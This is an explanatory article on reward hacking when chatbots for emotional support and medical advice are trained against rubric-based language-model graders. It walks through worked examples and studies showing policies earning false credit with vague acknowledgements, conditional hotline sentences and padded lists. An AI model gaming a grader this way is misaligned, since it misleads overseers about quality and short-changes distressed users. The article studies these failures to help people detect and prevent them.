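# Reward hacking of rubric-based graders when training chatbots for user wellbeing

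## How a clinician's rubric becomes a training reward

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring procedure scores each one, and training makes the kinds of reply that scored well more frequent. For chatbots that talk with people about stress, grief, sleep or suicidal thoughts, the score can come from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for judging a reply to a given conversation. Clinicians write the rubric, and a second language model, the grader, applies it. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. For instance, a chatbot might learn to put a hotline number in every reply because the grader gives points for it, whether or not the person needs one.

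Researchers call the chatbot being trained the "policy" and each item in the rubric a "criterion". Much of the direct evidence on this kind of reward hacking comes from general medical questions and little from conversations about wellbeing, so it matters which setting a result comes from.

### Why a model does the grading

In mathematics and coding, a program can score an answer by comparing it with the known one or running the code against tests. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that open-ended questions in a field like medicine allow no such check, because a good answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe all at once. Emotional support is even harder to score, because the benefit of a helpful reply shows up days later, in whether the person slept or talked to a friend, and the training run records none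 of that.

Clinicians can judge a chatbot's replies, but they cannot judge enough of them to train it. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a small therapy chatbot on 13,093 simulated patient profiles. They generated four dialogues per profile, or 52,372 per pass, and report fifty passes. Two licensed practitioners annotated 116 dialogues for the same project. Clinicians therefore write down once what a good reply contains, and a model checks for it as many times as training requires.

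Developers can also use a preference reward model, which learns from people's choices between replies and gives each new reply one overall score. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the attraction of a rubric is that people can read and control it. A developer who dislikes what the policy has learned can see which criteria rewarded it.

Clinicians can play a large part in this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress, and reports 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. This result concerns expert involvement in general and doesn't show what a rubric reward contributes.

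### What the clinicians write

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others came from people trying to get models to make mistakes. HLTH (2025), a health industry outlet, reported that the criteria are specific to each conversation and that physicians weighted each one by how important they thought it was.

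The grader, GPT-4.1 in the original set-up, judges each criterion in a separate call and returns true or false. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it met, divided by the total positive points available. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reused this procedure to find out how much of HealthBench concerns mental health. Three licensed clinicians reviewed the candidates that a language model had picked out and kept 610 conversations, or 12.2% of the benchmark. The largest group, 112 conversations, deals with mental health around pregnancy and birth. Anxiety accounts for 84, and suicide and self-harm for 19. A good HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence about how a model responds to a suicidal user, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cite the benchmark in their model documentation.

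OpenAI published a more specialised benchmark, MentalHealthBench, in September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) credits more than 80 licensed mental health experts and argues that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and measured success with broad, predefined criteria. The new conversations are also meant to cover ordinary trouble, such as a difficult relationship, everyday stress or a friend who needs support. The figures for the benchmark's size come from a weaker source, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short Chinese news item labelled as AI-generated. It lists 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, 5,262 weighted criteria and experts from 22 countries. If those counts are right, each conversation has between four and five criteria on average, about half as many as in HealthBench, so a single mistaken verdict moves the score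 correspondingly further.

Both benchmarks are tests, but scoring a conversation against weighted criteria can just as easily produce a training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics of the same general form to train their policies on medical and science questions.

### From verdicts to a score

An invented case shows the arithmetic. A man lost his job on Friday, has not told his wife and lies awake at night. He writes to a chatbot. A clinician has written five criteria for this conversation:

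- acknowledges the layoff and the concealment (+5)
- asks about thoughts of self-harm (+5)
- names a source of human help (+4)
- offers one manageable next step (+3)
- gives a diagnosis (−3)

The negative weight marks something that the reply should avoid.

Reply A is short. It mentions the layoff and how lonely hiding it from his wife must be, asks him directly whether he has had thoughts of hurting himself, and suggests that tonight he write down the first sentence he would say to her. It doesn't name anyone he could call.

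Reply B is a template. It says that his feelings are valid and many people go through hard times, gives three hotlines to call "if you are ever thinking of harming yourself", and ends with a list of tips, one of which he could reasonably try before bed.

Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward for a reply like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

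Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds for the reply and 0 if not. A reply earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and the absolute weight of every negative criterion it avoids. Dividing by the sum of all absolute weights, here 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 20, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose that two graders, one lenient and one strict, agree about reply A and disagree about reply B:

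| Criterion | Weight | Reply A, both graders | Reply B, lenient grader | Reply B, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the layoff and the concealment | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Asks about thoughts of self-harm | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names a source of human help | +4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Offers one manageable next step | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a diagnosis (points for avoiding it) | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
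| **Score** | | **16/20 = 0.80** | **20/20 = 1.00** | **10/20 = 0.50** |

The lenient grader accepts "hard times" as an acknowledgement of the layoff and the secret, and counts the conditional sentence about hotlines as a question about self-harm. This is over-crediting, which means marking a criterion as met when a more careful grader says it is not. The strict grader avoids both mistakes but deducts nothing for the excessive tips, because no criterion mentions padding. This is a rubric gap, a quality that matters but that no criterion rewards or penalises.

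HealthBench's formula gives slightly different numbers because it divides by the positive points only, 17 in this case. Reply A would get 13/17, or 0.76. An empty reply would get 0, whereas the formula above gives it 3/20 for not diagnosing anyone. Under a fixed rubric, the choice of formula matters little for training because either score equals the other multiplied by one constant, plus a second constant, and the next stage of training cancels both constants.

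### One training step

A training step starts with one conversation or, more often, a batch of them. For each conversation, the policy writes several replies, with enough randomness that they differ. The grader judges every reply on every criterion, and the formula turns those verdicts into scores. HealthBench's procedure uses a separate grader call for each criterion, so grading four replies on five criteria takes twenty calls for one conversation. This makes a cheap grader tempting, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite cost as one reason weak graders remain common.

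Next comes the comparison within the group. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the training method in both the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues and in TherapyGym. It asks how far each reply's score lies from the average of its own group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

The result $A_j$ is the advantage of reply $j$ in a group of $K$ replies. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

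When replies A and B form a group of two, the lenient grader's scores are 0.80 for A and 1.00 for B. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so A has an advantage of −1 and B has +1, and training reinforces B's template. The strict grader uses the same clinician's rubric, word for word, but scores A at 0.80 and B at 0.50. The mean is then 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has −1.

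Real groups are larger, which makes the problem somewhat worse. In a group of four where three replies resemble A and one resembles B, the lenient grader's scores are 0.80 three times and 1.00 once. The advantages are about −0.58 for each attentive reply and +1.73 for the template. So a trick that appears in only one of four attempts is reinforced three times as strongly as each ordinary reply is discouraged.

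The last stage updates the policy's parameters. In the version of GRPO that Huang and colleagues write out, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply gets the same advantage as the whole reply. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much an update can gain by moving a token's probability away from its old value. The update contains no information about which part of reply B earned the points, so the validation, the hotlines and the tips all become more likely. Training separates the features that tend to accompany high scores from the rest only over many groups, and those scores depend on what the grader credits.

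Because GRPO compares replies within a group, whatever all the replies share has no effect on the advantages. Neither reply in the example gives a diagnosis, so that criterion has no influence, however important the clinician thought it. A grader's general severity has no effect either. Flathers and colleagues had three graders score the replies of 20 models to the 610 mental health conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 0.045 below it. If a grader is lenient by the same amount on every reply, GRPO subtracts that amount out. Leniency does damage when it favours one kind of reply, as with the lenient grader and the template.

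The three graders also ranked the 20 models almost identically, which is encouraging for comparing models. Training, however, requires a grader to correctly order a few replies by the same policy to the same person. Graders can disagree about many such groups of replies even when their averages over hundreds of conversations agree closely.

### When the score rises and the help does not

The proxy score is the score from the grader used in training. It stands in for whether the reply was good for the person, which nobody can measure directly. To check whether the proxy score still tracks this, researchers need a separate score for the same replies. Mahmoud and colleagues use a reference score, for which three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubric and take no part in training. The prompts, replies, criteria and weights are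 identical, so any gap between the two scores comes from the grader. The researchers treat the panel as a stronger reference and explicitly not as the truth. Because the panel applies the same rubric, every rubric gap affects the reference score too.

In the layoff example, suppose the strict grader supplies the reference score. A policy that moves from reply A to reply B raises its proxy score from 0.80 to 1.00 but lowers its reference score from 0.80 to 0.50, which is a clear case of reward hacking. It is a milder case of reward hacking when the proxy score rises and quality does not change.

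A rising proxy score is not enough by itself to tell whether replies are getting better. Training on a rubric often improves replies, at least for a while, but the policy can also raise its score by increasingly exploiting the grader's errors, and both can happen at once. The policy can do this without anything like an intention to deceive. A grader that misreads one reply in twenty would be tolerable if the replies stayed the same, but the misread replies get inflated scores, so each training update makes them more common.

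### A therapy chatbot trained on clinical scores

TherapyGym did train a model on clinical scores, in a setting much closer to wellbeing than the medical questions are. Unlike the rubrics discussed so far, its scoring applies the same scales to every dialogue. Huang and colleagues took these scales from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to rate human therapists who practise cognitive behavioural therapy. Each skill, such as pacing, collaboration or setting homework, gets a mark from 0 to 6. The original scale has eleven skills, but the researchers dropped guided discovery and the application of specific techniques because human raters agreed too little about them to give a usable signal.

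The loop runs as follows. A small model, Qwen3-4B, plays the therapist. Another, Gemma3-4B, plays a patient according to one of the 13,093 profiles, which the team had expanded from an original 106. They exchange up to ten turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the grader, then reads the whole dialogue, marks the skills and raises up to four safety flags: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or the person's trouble functioning in daily life. The reward is

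$$R(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i \frac{\text{CTRS}_i(d)}{6} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j\, s_j(d)$$

where $\text{CTRS}_i(d)$ is the mark of dialogue $d$ on skill $i$, $s_j(d)$ is 1 if the grader raised safety flag $j$, and the weights $w_i$ and penalties $\lambda_j$ are for the developer to choose. GRPO compares the four dialogues for each profile and updates the therapist model.

Even before training began, the grader's marks matched those of the human experts only moderately, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean the same ordering). Human raters agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.58. The researchers had also checked the grader on dialogues by models that had only been prompted, which is an easier test than dialogues by a policy trained against the grader.

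With training, the grader's average skill mark rose from 0.16 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marks from clinicians who did not know which model they were rating rose similarly, from 0.10 to 0.60. In one transcript, a simulated patient said that writing down feelings brought the fear back. The untrained model proposed grounding techniques or breathing exercises, while the trained one slowed down and asked where in the body the fear was strongest. This is the opposite of a drift towards reply B, and it suggests that training on clinical scores given by a model need not end in empty templates. However, the clinicians used the same rating scale as the grader, and the patients were simulated. The clinicians' marks are therefore evidence that the grader applied the scale sensibly, but not that a high mark means a real person would have been helped.

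The safety results are less clear. Before training, the average violation rate over the four flags was 0.38 in both the grader's and the clinicians' ratings. After training, it was 0.13 in the grader's ratings and 0.20 in the clinicians'. Reward hacking would produce a gap in this direction, but the team had set aside only 20 patient profiles for validation, so the gap may come down to a few dialogues. A run without the safety penalties gave a firmer result. Its violation rate ended at 0.43 instead of 0.13, slightly worse than the untrained model's, so the skill marks alone did not make the policy safer.

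## Grader mistakes and missing criteria

Over-crediting and rubric gaps both favour reply B in the layoff example, but they need different remedies. A developer can reduce over-crediting by using a more careful grader with the same rubric. This does not fix a rubric gap, because the new grader only applies the incomplete rubric more faithfully.

Grader mistakes and missing criteria look the same during training because both show up as a rising proxy score. Researchers can tell them apart with two comparisons. The first is to have better graders apply the same rubric to the same replies. Any points that disappear were over-credited. The second is to have judges compare the replies without the rubric. If the same careful grader models prefer the trained policy with the rubric but the untrained one without it, the rubric is at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons.

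### Four runs and a panel

All four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B graded the other. The GRPO settings were identical, with sixteen replies per prompt. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection that an automated pipeline generates from reference answers, so no clinician wrote the criteria used in training.

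Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one after comparing candidate graders with the majority verdict of the reference panel on replies from the untrained model. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In medicine, it wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly denied credit for 6.8%.

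Every measurement of over-crediting in these runs depends on the panel's accuracy. The researchers compared all the graders with about 3,200 pass or fail labels per domain from medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, which is scored out of 100 and gives passes and fails equal importance. Panel members scored between 79 and 82. The strong grader scored 80.2 in medicine and the weak one 76.3. The panel is therefore a decent stand-in for experts but no better than the strong grader, and some of the "mistakes" it finds in the strong grader's verdicts are probably disagreements between similarly accurate graders. The expert labels were also for older models' replies to other prompts, so they don't show how accurate the panel is on replies from a policy trained against a grader.

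In medicine, the weak grader was only four points worse than the strong one when both were checked against the experts. Even this small gap matters when choosing a cheap grader, because training made it much more consequential.

### Over-crediting grows during training

Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate to follow this. As training proceeds, the grader credits criteria that it did not credit earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

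$$\text{exploitation rate} = P(\text{whole panel rejects} \mid \text{training grader newly credits})$$

Suppose an early version of the policy gives the man who lost his job one sensible tip and nothing else, and a later version writes reply B. The lenient grader credits reply B with three more criteria than the earlier reply: the acknowledgement, the question about self-harm and the source of human help. If the panel agrees with the strict grader, it rejects the first two, so the exploitation rate is two in three.

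In medicine, the share of the weak grader's new credits that went to something the whole panel said was absent rose from 39% to 65% during training. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound because a single dissenting panel member keeps a credit out of the count.

The rate has a blind spot. If the earlier reply had been A, the lenient grader would already have credited the acknowledgement and the question, both deservedly. Moving to reply B would replace two honest credits with two false ones, but neither would be new, so the rate would record nothing. The reference score does catch this kind of loss. In the medical run with the weak grader, it rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, levelled off, and stood at 0.36 at step 450. The policy was still better by the panel's standards than before training, but it had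 stopped improving halfway through. (The researchers also found a warning sign for this moment that needs no panel, which they call the self-internalization gap.)

HealthBench gives a view from outside the training data. The researchers scored both medical policies every 50 steps on the same 1,000 conversations, with physician-written criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
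|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The choice of grader hardly matters for the first 200 steps. Then the policy trained with the weak grader starts to get worse, while the other keeps improving until step 350 and then stays roughly level. By the end, the weak-grader policy has lost 19% of its gain, based on the paper's scores, though the paper's text puts the loss at 25%. A developer who compared the two graders in a short trial would have concluded that the weak one was good enough.

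Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance. The rise in the exploitation rate is less likely to be, because it recurred when the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, even though the larger models wrote better replies throughout.

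Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing differently in *Rubric Dropout*, which shares an author with the Mahmoud study and so is not a fully independent check. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The score given by GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score given by Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. Between steps 400 and 600, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Claude did not on about 40% of all criteria, and the reverse never exceeded 3.1%.

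In the medical test by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit to the untrained model's replies only about 1.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld it. On a trained policy's replies, Yang and colleagues found more than ten wrongly given credits for every one wrongly withheld. The comparison is rough because the prompts, policies and reference graders differ, but one would expect this change if training steers a policy towards replies that the grader overrates.

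*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has evidence that over-crediting isn't peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, which is an old model by now. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics with a grader from the Doubao family. A related Doubao model and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the replies on physician-written criteria not used in training. For the untrained model's replies, the Doubao model passed 27.5% of the criteria contrary to DeepSeek's verdict. After training, that share was between 44% and 46% in each of three runs with different seeds.

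### A cheap grader can still be good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that these results call for the best grader a developer can afford. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench with up to twelve different graders and had three frontier models score the results. The open-weight Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6 in its more careful grading set-up. On the mixed evaluation set, the 8B policy trained with Gemma scored 0.45, and the one trained with the much more expensive Grok 4.20 scored 0.46.

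A grader's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well it would train a policy. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it reached only 0.37. On the harder HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, but when Qwen3 8B graded a policy built from Qwen3 8B, that policy ended up worse than before training.

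This is compatible with the exploitation results. Cheap graders aren't always weak, and Plesner and colleagues' shortlist of inexpensive candidates includes GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the Mahmoud experiments. A 1.7B policy trained with their really poor grader, LFM2 24B, ended well below its starting point. More importantly, they measured agreement on a fixed set of replies. A grader can do well on those and still have a blind spot that a policy learns to exploit after a few hundred steps. They ran no dedicated test for reward hacking, and their runs lasted only about 100 steps (though with large batches, so the step counts aren't directly comparable). Their result is a good reason not to choose a grader by price, but it is little evidence of how long a policy could train against any of these graders before exploiting it.

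### Three ways to earn false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at why the grader gives false credit. For each criterion that the training grader credited and the whole panel rejected, GPT-5.4 read all four explanations and described the structural mistake in one sentence, without the medical content. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. Three broad kinds of mistake recur, and all three can occur in the layoff example.

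A grader may award full points to a reply that meets only part of a compound criterion. The clinician's first criterion covers both the layoff and its concealment. A reply that begins "Losing your job on a Friday is a horrible way to start a weekend" but doesn't mention the wife addresses only the layoff, yet a careless grader gives it all five points. Similarly, when a criterion requires three explained items, a grader may accept two, or three that the reply names but doesn't explain. Graders made this mistake in these experiments even though the grading prompt explicitly said that every part must be present.

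A grader can treat implied content as if the reply had stated it. The lenient grader did this when it counted reply B's conditional sentence about hotlines as a question about self-harm. The same mistake occurs when a reply makes a recommendation without giving the reason, and the grader overlooks that the criterion requires both.

A grader can mistake a loose topical match for a met criterion. The lenient grader did this when it accepted "hard times" as acknowledging the layoff and the secret. A grader might also accept "lean on your support network" for the criterion about naming a source of human help, although the reply names nobody.

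The second kind of mistake seems the most worrying for emotional support. Readers may be able to fill in a medical fact that a reply only implies, but a chatbot has to ask about suicidal thoughts directly, because someone who would answer a direct question can read past a conditional clause. This is an inference from how such conversations work, since the classified mistakes all came from medical and science replies. The categories also rest on the graders' written explanations for their verdicts, and a language model's explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

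In all three kinds, false credit is easier for the policy to earn than real credit. One vague sentence can pass for an acknowledgement in thousands of conversations, while a real acknowledgement has to use what the particular person wrote. Once the policy produces such a vague sentence by chance and the grader accepts it, GRPO can easily reinforce it.

### When the grader is right and the reply is worse

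The strong grader fixed much of this, so the medical policy trained with it is useful for finding rubric gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues compared this policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The treatment of ties affects these percentages. The paper's cross-tabulation leaves out the 68 of 500 prompts on which either kind of judgement ended in a tie. Among the remaining 432, the trained policy wins 86.3% with the rubric and the untrained model wins 82.2% without it. The lower headline figures correspond to 429 and 392 prompts out of 500, so they probably keep ties in the denominator. The reversal appears whether or not ties are included. On 304 of the 432 prompts (70%), the rubric favours the trained policy and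 the rubric-free comparison favours the untrained model.

The rubric-free judges also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the exercise on HealthBench:

| Dimension | RubricHub, untrained | RubricHub, trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
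| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The policy learned to include more material in its replies, but nearly everything else about them got worse. The researchers' explanation is that about 90% of the weight in the RubricHub rubrics rewards a reply for including something, so adding material could raise the score a lot, while adding errors could lower it only a little. The replies nearly tripled in length. The researchers call this a correlation because they did not test the explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

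The rubric-free judges were not entirely neutral, though. Their instructions made conciseness one of the five dimensions and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with those instructions will give lower scores to a policy that has learned to write long lists. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to this bias, because all three judges reported it separately and readers of a medical answer care about accuracy.

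The HealthBench column is probably the better guide to what a clinician-written rubric would do, and the effect is much smaller there. On the 718 prompts without ties, the trained policy won 68% of comparisons with the rubric, and the untrained model won 57% without it. Training still used the RubricHub criteria, so the result only shows how that policy performs on HealthBench questions. Nobody has yet shown what happens to a policy trained on a clinician's wellbeing rubric. Such a rubric may well have larger gaps, because RubricHub rubrics average 26 criteria per prompt, far more than those of HealthBench or MentalHealthBench, and training can sacrifice any quality the clinicians leave out.

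Better grading helps somewhat even with qualities that the rubric omits. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. A likely reason is that the two faults worsen each other. If a grader accepts a bare mention as an explanation, the policy can pack many more mentions into a reply, which increases both the false credit and the unpenalised padding.

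### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the rubric-free comparison with three seeds per setting and two judges from different model families, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. In medicine, both again preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of decided pairs respectively. Ties matter even more here, because DeepSeek gave no stable preference in 93 of 300 pairs. It chose the untrained model in 136 and the trained one in 71, so it preferred the untrained model in less than half of all pairs. DeepSeek's 65.7% also had a standard deviation of 13 points between seeds, so results from a single training run can be very misleading.

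Outside medicine, the reversal mostly disappears. Both judges preferred the trained policy in general dialogue and in creative and practical writing. They disagreed on science, where DeepSeek almost always preferred the trained policy and GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained one. So training on a rubric does not always make replies worse in ways that the rubric misses. Emotional support resembles medicine in that it involves urgent decisions and safety advice, but it also resembles dialogue, and these results don't show which pattern it would follow.

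The paper also disputes the diagnosis. A rubric score is a sum, so a policy can make up for missing what matters most by collecting easier points elsewhere, even if the rubric contains every relevant criterion and the grader makes no mistakes. Under the layoff rubric, a reply that acknowledges the layoff and the secret, names a counsellor and suggests a next step, but never asks about self-harm, scores 15/20, or 0.75. A reply that acknowledges both things, asks about self-harm and then stops to let the man answer scores 13/20, or 0.65. GRPO would therefore reinforce the first reply and discourage the second. If the clinician thinks the question has to come first, the error is in adding up the points rather than in the five criteria.

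The researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and regrading them. Naming one more relevant item, without analyzing it, raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained new policies on the same criteria, word for word, but put them in groups that earned points only if the reply met every criterion in the group. On a set of physician-written criteria kept out of training, the untrained model scored 54.1. Training with ordinary addition of points lowered the score to 26.0, while training with groups gave 34.9. In a separate run, the researchers kept ordinary addition but added one criterion to every rubric, which required the reply to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person. That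 run scored 34.2. Each change therefore recovered only around a third of the loss.

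## Safety phrases and hotline referrals

A rubric that adds up points rewards a policy for collecting the easy ones, and points for safety phrases are among the easiest. A sentence such as "If you ever think about harming yourself, call 988" (the US crisis line) fits almost any conversation about feelings. The policy can produce it without using anything the person wrote, and the grader only has to check that it appears in the reply.

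Clinicians find such criteria easy to judge too. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to people in suicidal or self-harm crises and asked three clinicians to judge some of the replies. On average, two clinicians gave the same verdict on 89.5% of the criteria about crisis resources, but on only 75.1% of those about recognising the person's distress. According to the researchers, this is because judging a resource criterion means checking whether identifiable content is there, while judging a recognition criterion means deciding whether the reply did something well enough. The language models that graded the replies also matched the clinicians much better on resources than on recognition.

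When a chatbot learns to add unneeded hotline referrals to raise its score, the main problem is the rubric. If the rubric gives credit for any referral, even a careful grader will correctly credit every referral, whether or not the person needed it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one training conversation in five involves a real risk of suicide, and that its rubric gives 4 of 20 points for a referral. The other four rubrics don't mention referrals. A policy that adds a hotline to every reply gains 0.20 on the conversation with the risk and nothing on the other four, or 0.04 on average. A policy that refers only people who seem at risk, and recognises four out of five of them, gains 0.032 on average. Even perfect recognition would only tie with the indiscriminate policy, because no rubric deducts points for a needless referral.

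Many clinicians might accept some unneeded hotline referrals to avoid missing a needed one, since users can skip a phone number in a second and leaving it out could lead to a death. This is a good reason to include a number when in doubt, but it doesn't make the referral criterion a good training reward. The criterion gives the same score to a policy that recognises danger and one that adds the number to every reply, though only the first can adapt the rest of its reply to the danger.

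### What happened to medical disclaimers

The best measurements come from medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 RubricHub criteria by what the grader must check. Presence criteria, which a reply meets by including something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which a reply meets by avoiding something such as a false claim, made up 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

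The exact split depends on some debatable classifications. For example, the researchers counted clear, jargon-free language as something a reply includes, but it could equally be counted as avoiding jargon. Without the style criteria, the presence criteria would still account for 78.9% of the weight in RubricHub and 67.5% in HealthBench.

The table shows how often replies met each kind of criterion before and after training on RubricHub with the strong grader:

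| Kind of criterion | Weight in RubricHub | Met, before → after | Weight in HealthBench | Met, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% → 58.4% | 4.7% | 40.1% → 48.7% |
| Lists items | 17.9% | 28.0% → 46.1% | 12.6% | 32.5% → 43.2% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% → 33.7% | 31.6% | 32.6% → 41.2% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% → 60.4% | 18.6% | 45.4% → 56.2% |
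| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% → 59.9% | 8.6% | 59.1% → 60.3% |
| Makes no false claims | 3.6% | 36.2% → 39.1% | 7.8% | 68.5% → 73.2% |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% → 53.0% | 14.7% | 73.9% → 69.4% |

On RubricHub, safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, by 34.9 points. They carry 8.4% of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the total gain (2.9 of 13.5 points). These scores come from the reference panel's verdicts, so the rise reflects disclaimers the policy actually added rather than over-crediting by the training grader.

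Yet the rubric-free judges' average safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7. The judges had instructions to mark replies down for missing caveats, so the extra disclaimers should have helped. But the untrained model's rating was already fairly high, which left little room for improvement, and the policy's loss of accuracy may have cancelled out a real benefit from the disclaimers. The result shows that a policy can improve enormously on safety criteria without judges rating it any safer, but not that the disclaimers were useless.

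The gain in disclaimers was smaller on HealthBench, where judged safety barely changed, but the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria. A policy that did might show a larger gain, because HealthBench gives safety disclaimers 18.6% of the weight, more than twice their share in RubricHub. Clinicians who write their own rubric may therefore balance presence and absence criteria better overall but reward disclaimers more.

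These results all concern medical disclaimers, typically advice to consult a healthcare provider. The experiment did not track hotline numbers, so applying the results to hotlines is an inference. It seems fairly safe because a stock sentence is enough to satisfy the grader in both cases, but the effect could be much larger or smaller under a wellbeing rubric.

### How a crisis criterion spreads to ordinary distress

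A referral criterion can affect conversations that its author never had in mind. With GRPO, this would happen as follows:

1. A clinician writes a referral criterion for a conversation with a suicidal user. Training reinforces the replies that contain a hotline.
2. The same parameters produce the replies to everyone else, so the hotline sentence also starts to appear when a student is nervous about an exam.
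3. The student's rubric has no criterion about referrals. A reply with the hotline scores the same as one without it, and nothing pushes the sentence back out.
4. Eventually, nearly every reply to the student contains the sentence. A penalty for needless referrals would now change little, because nearly every reply in the group would lose the same points.

How often the chatbot gives a hotline number to users who don't need it depends on how well the policy distinguishes a bad week from a dangerous one. A capable model can learn to give the number only in situations where doing so earned points during training. But the rubric provides no incentive to learn this distinction, and early in training a weak policy can't reliably make it.

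Criteria can also spread through the way developers produce rubrics. DistressBench has 718 conversations, each with its own rubric. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from a clinician's notes, and the clinician then revised them. The drafting prompt had a fixed list of seven dimensions, including disclaimers, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a clinician. As a result, every draft the researchers saved had a disclaimer criterion, regardless of the case.

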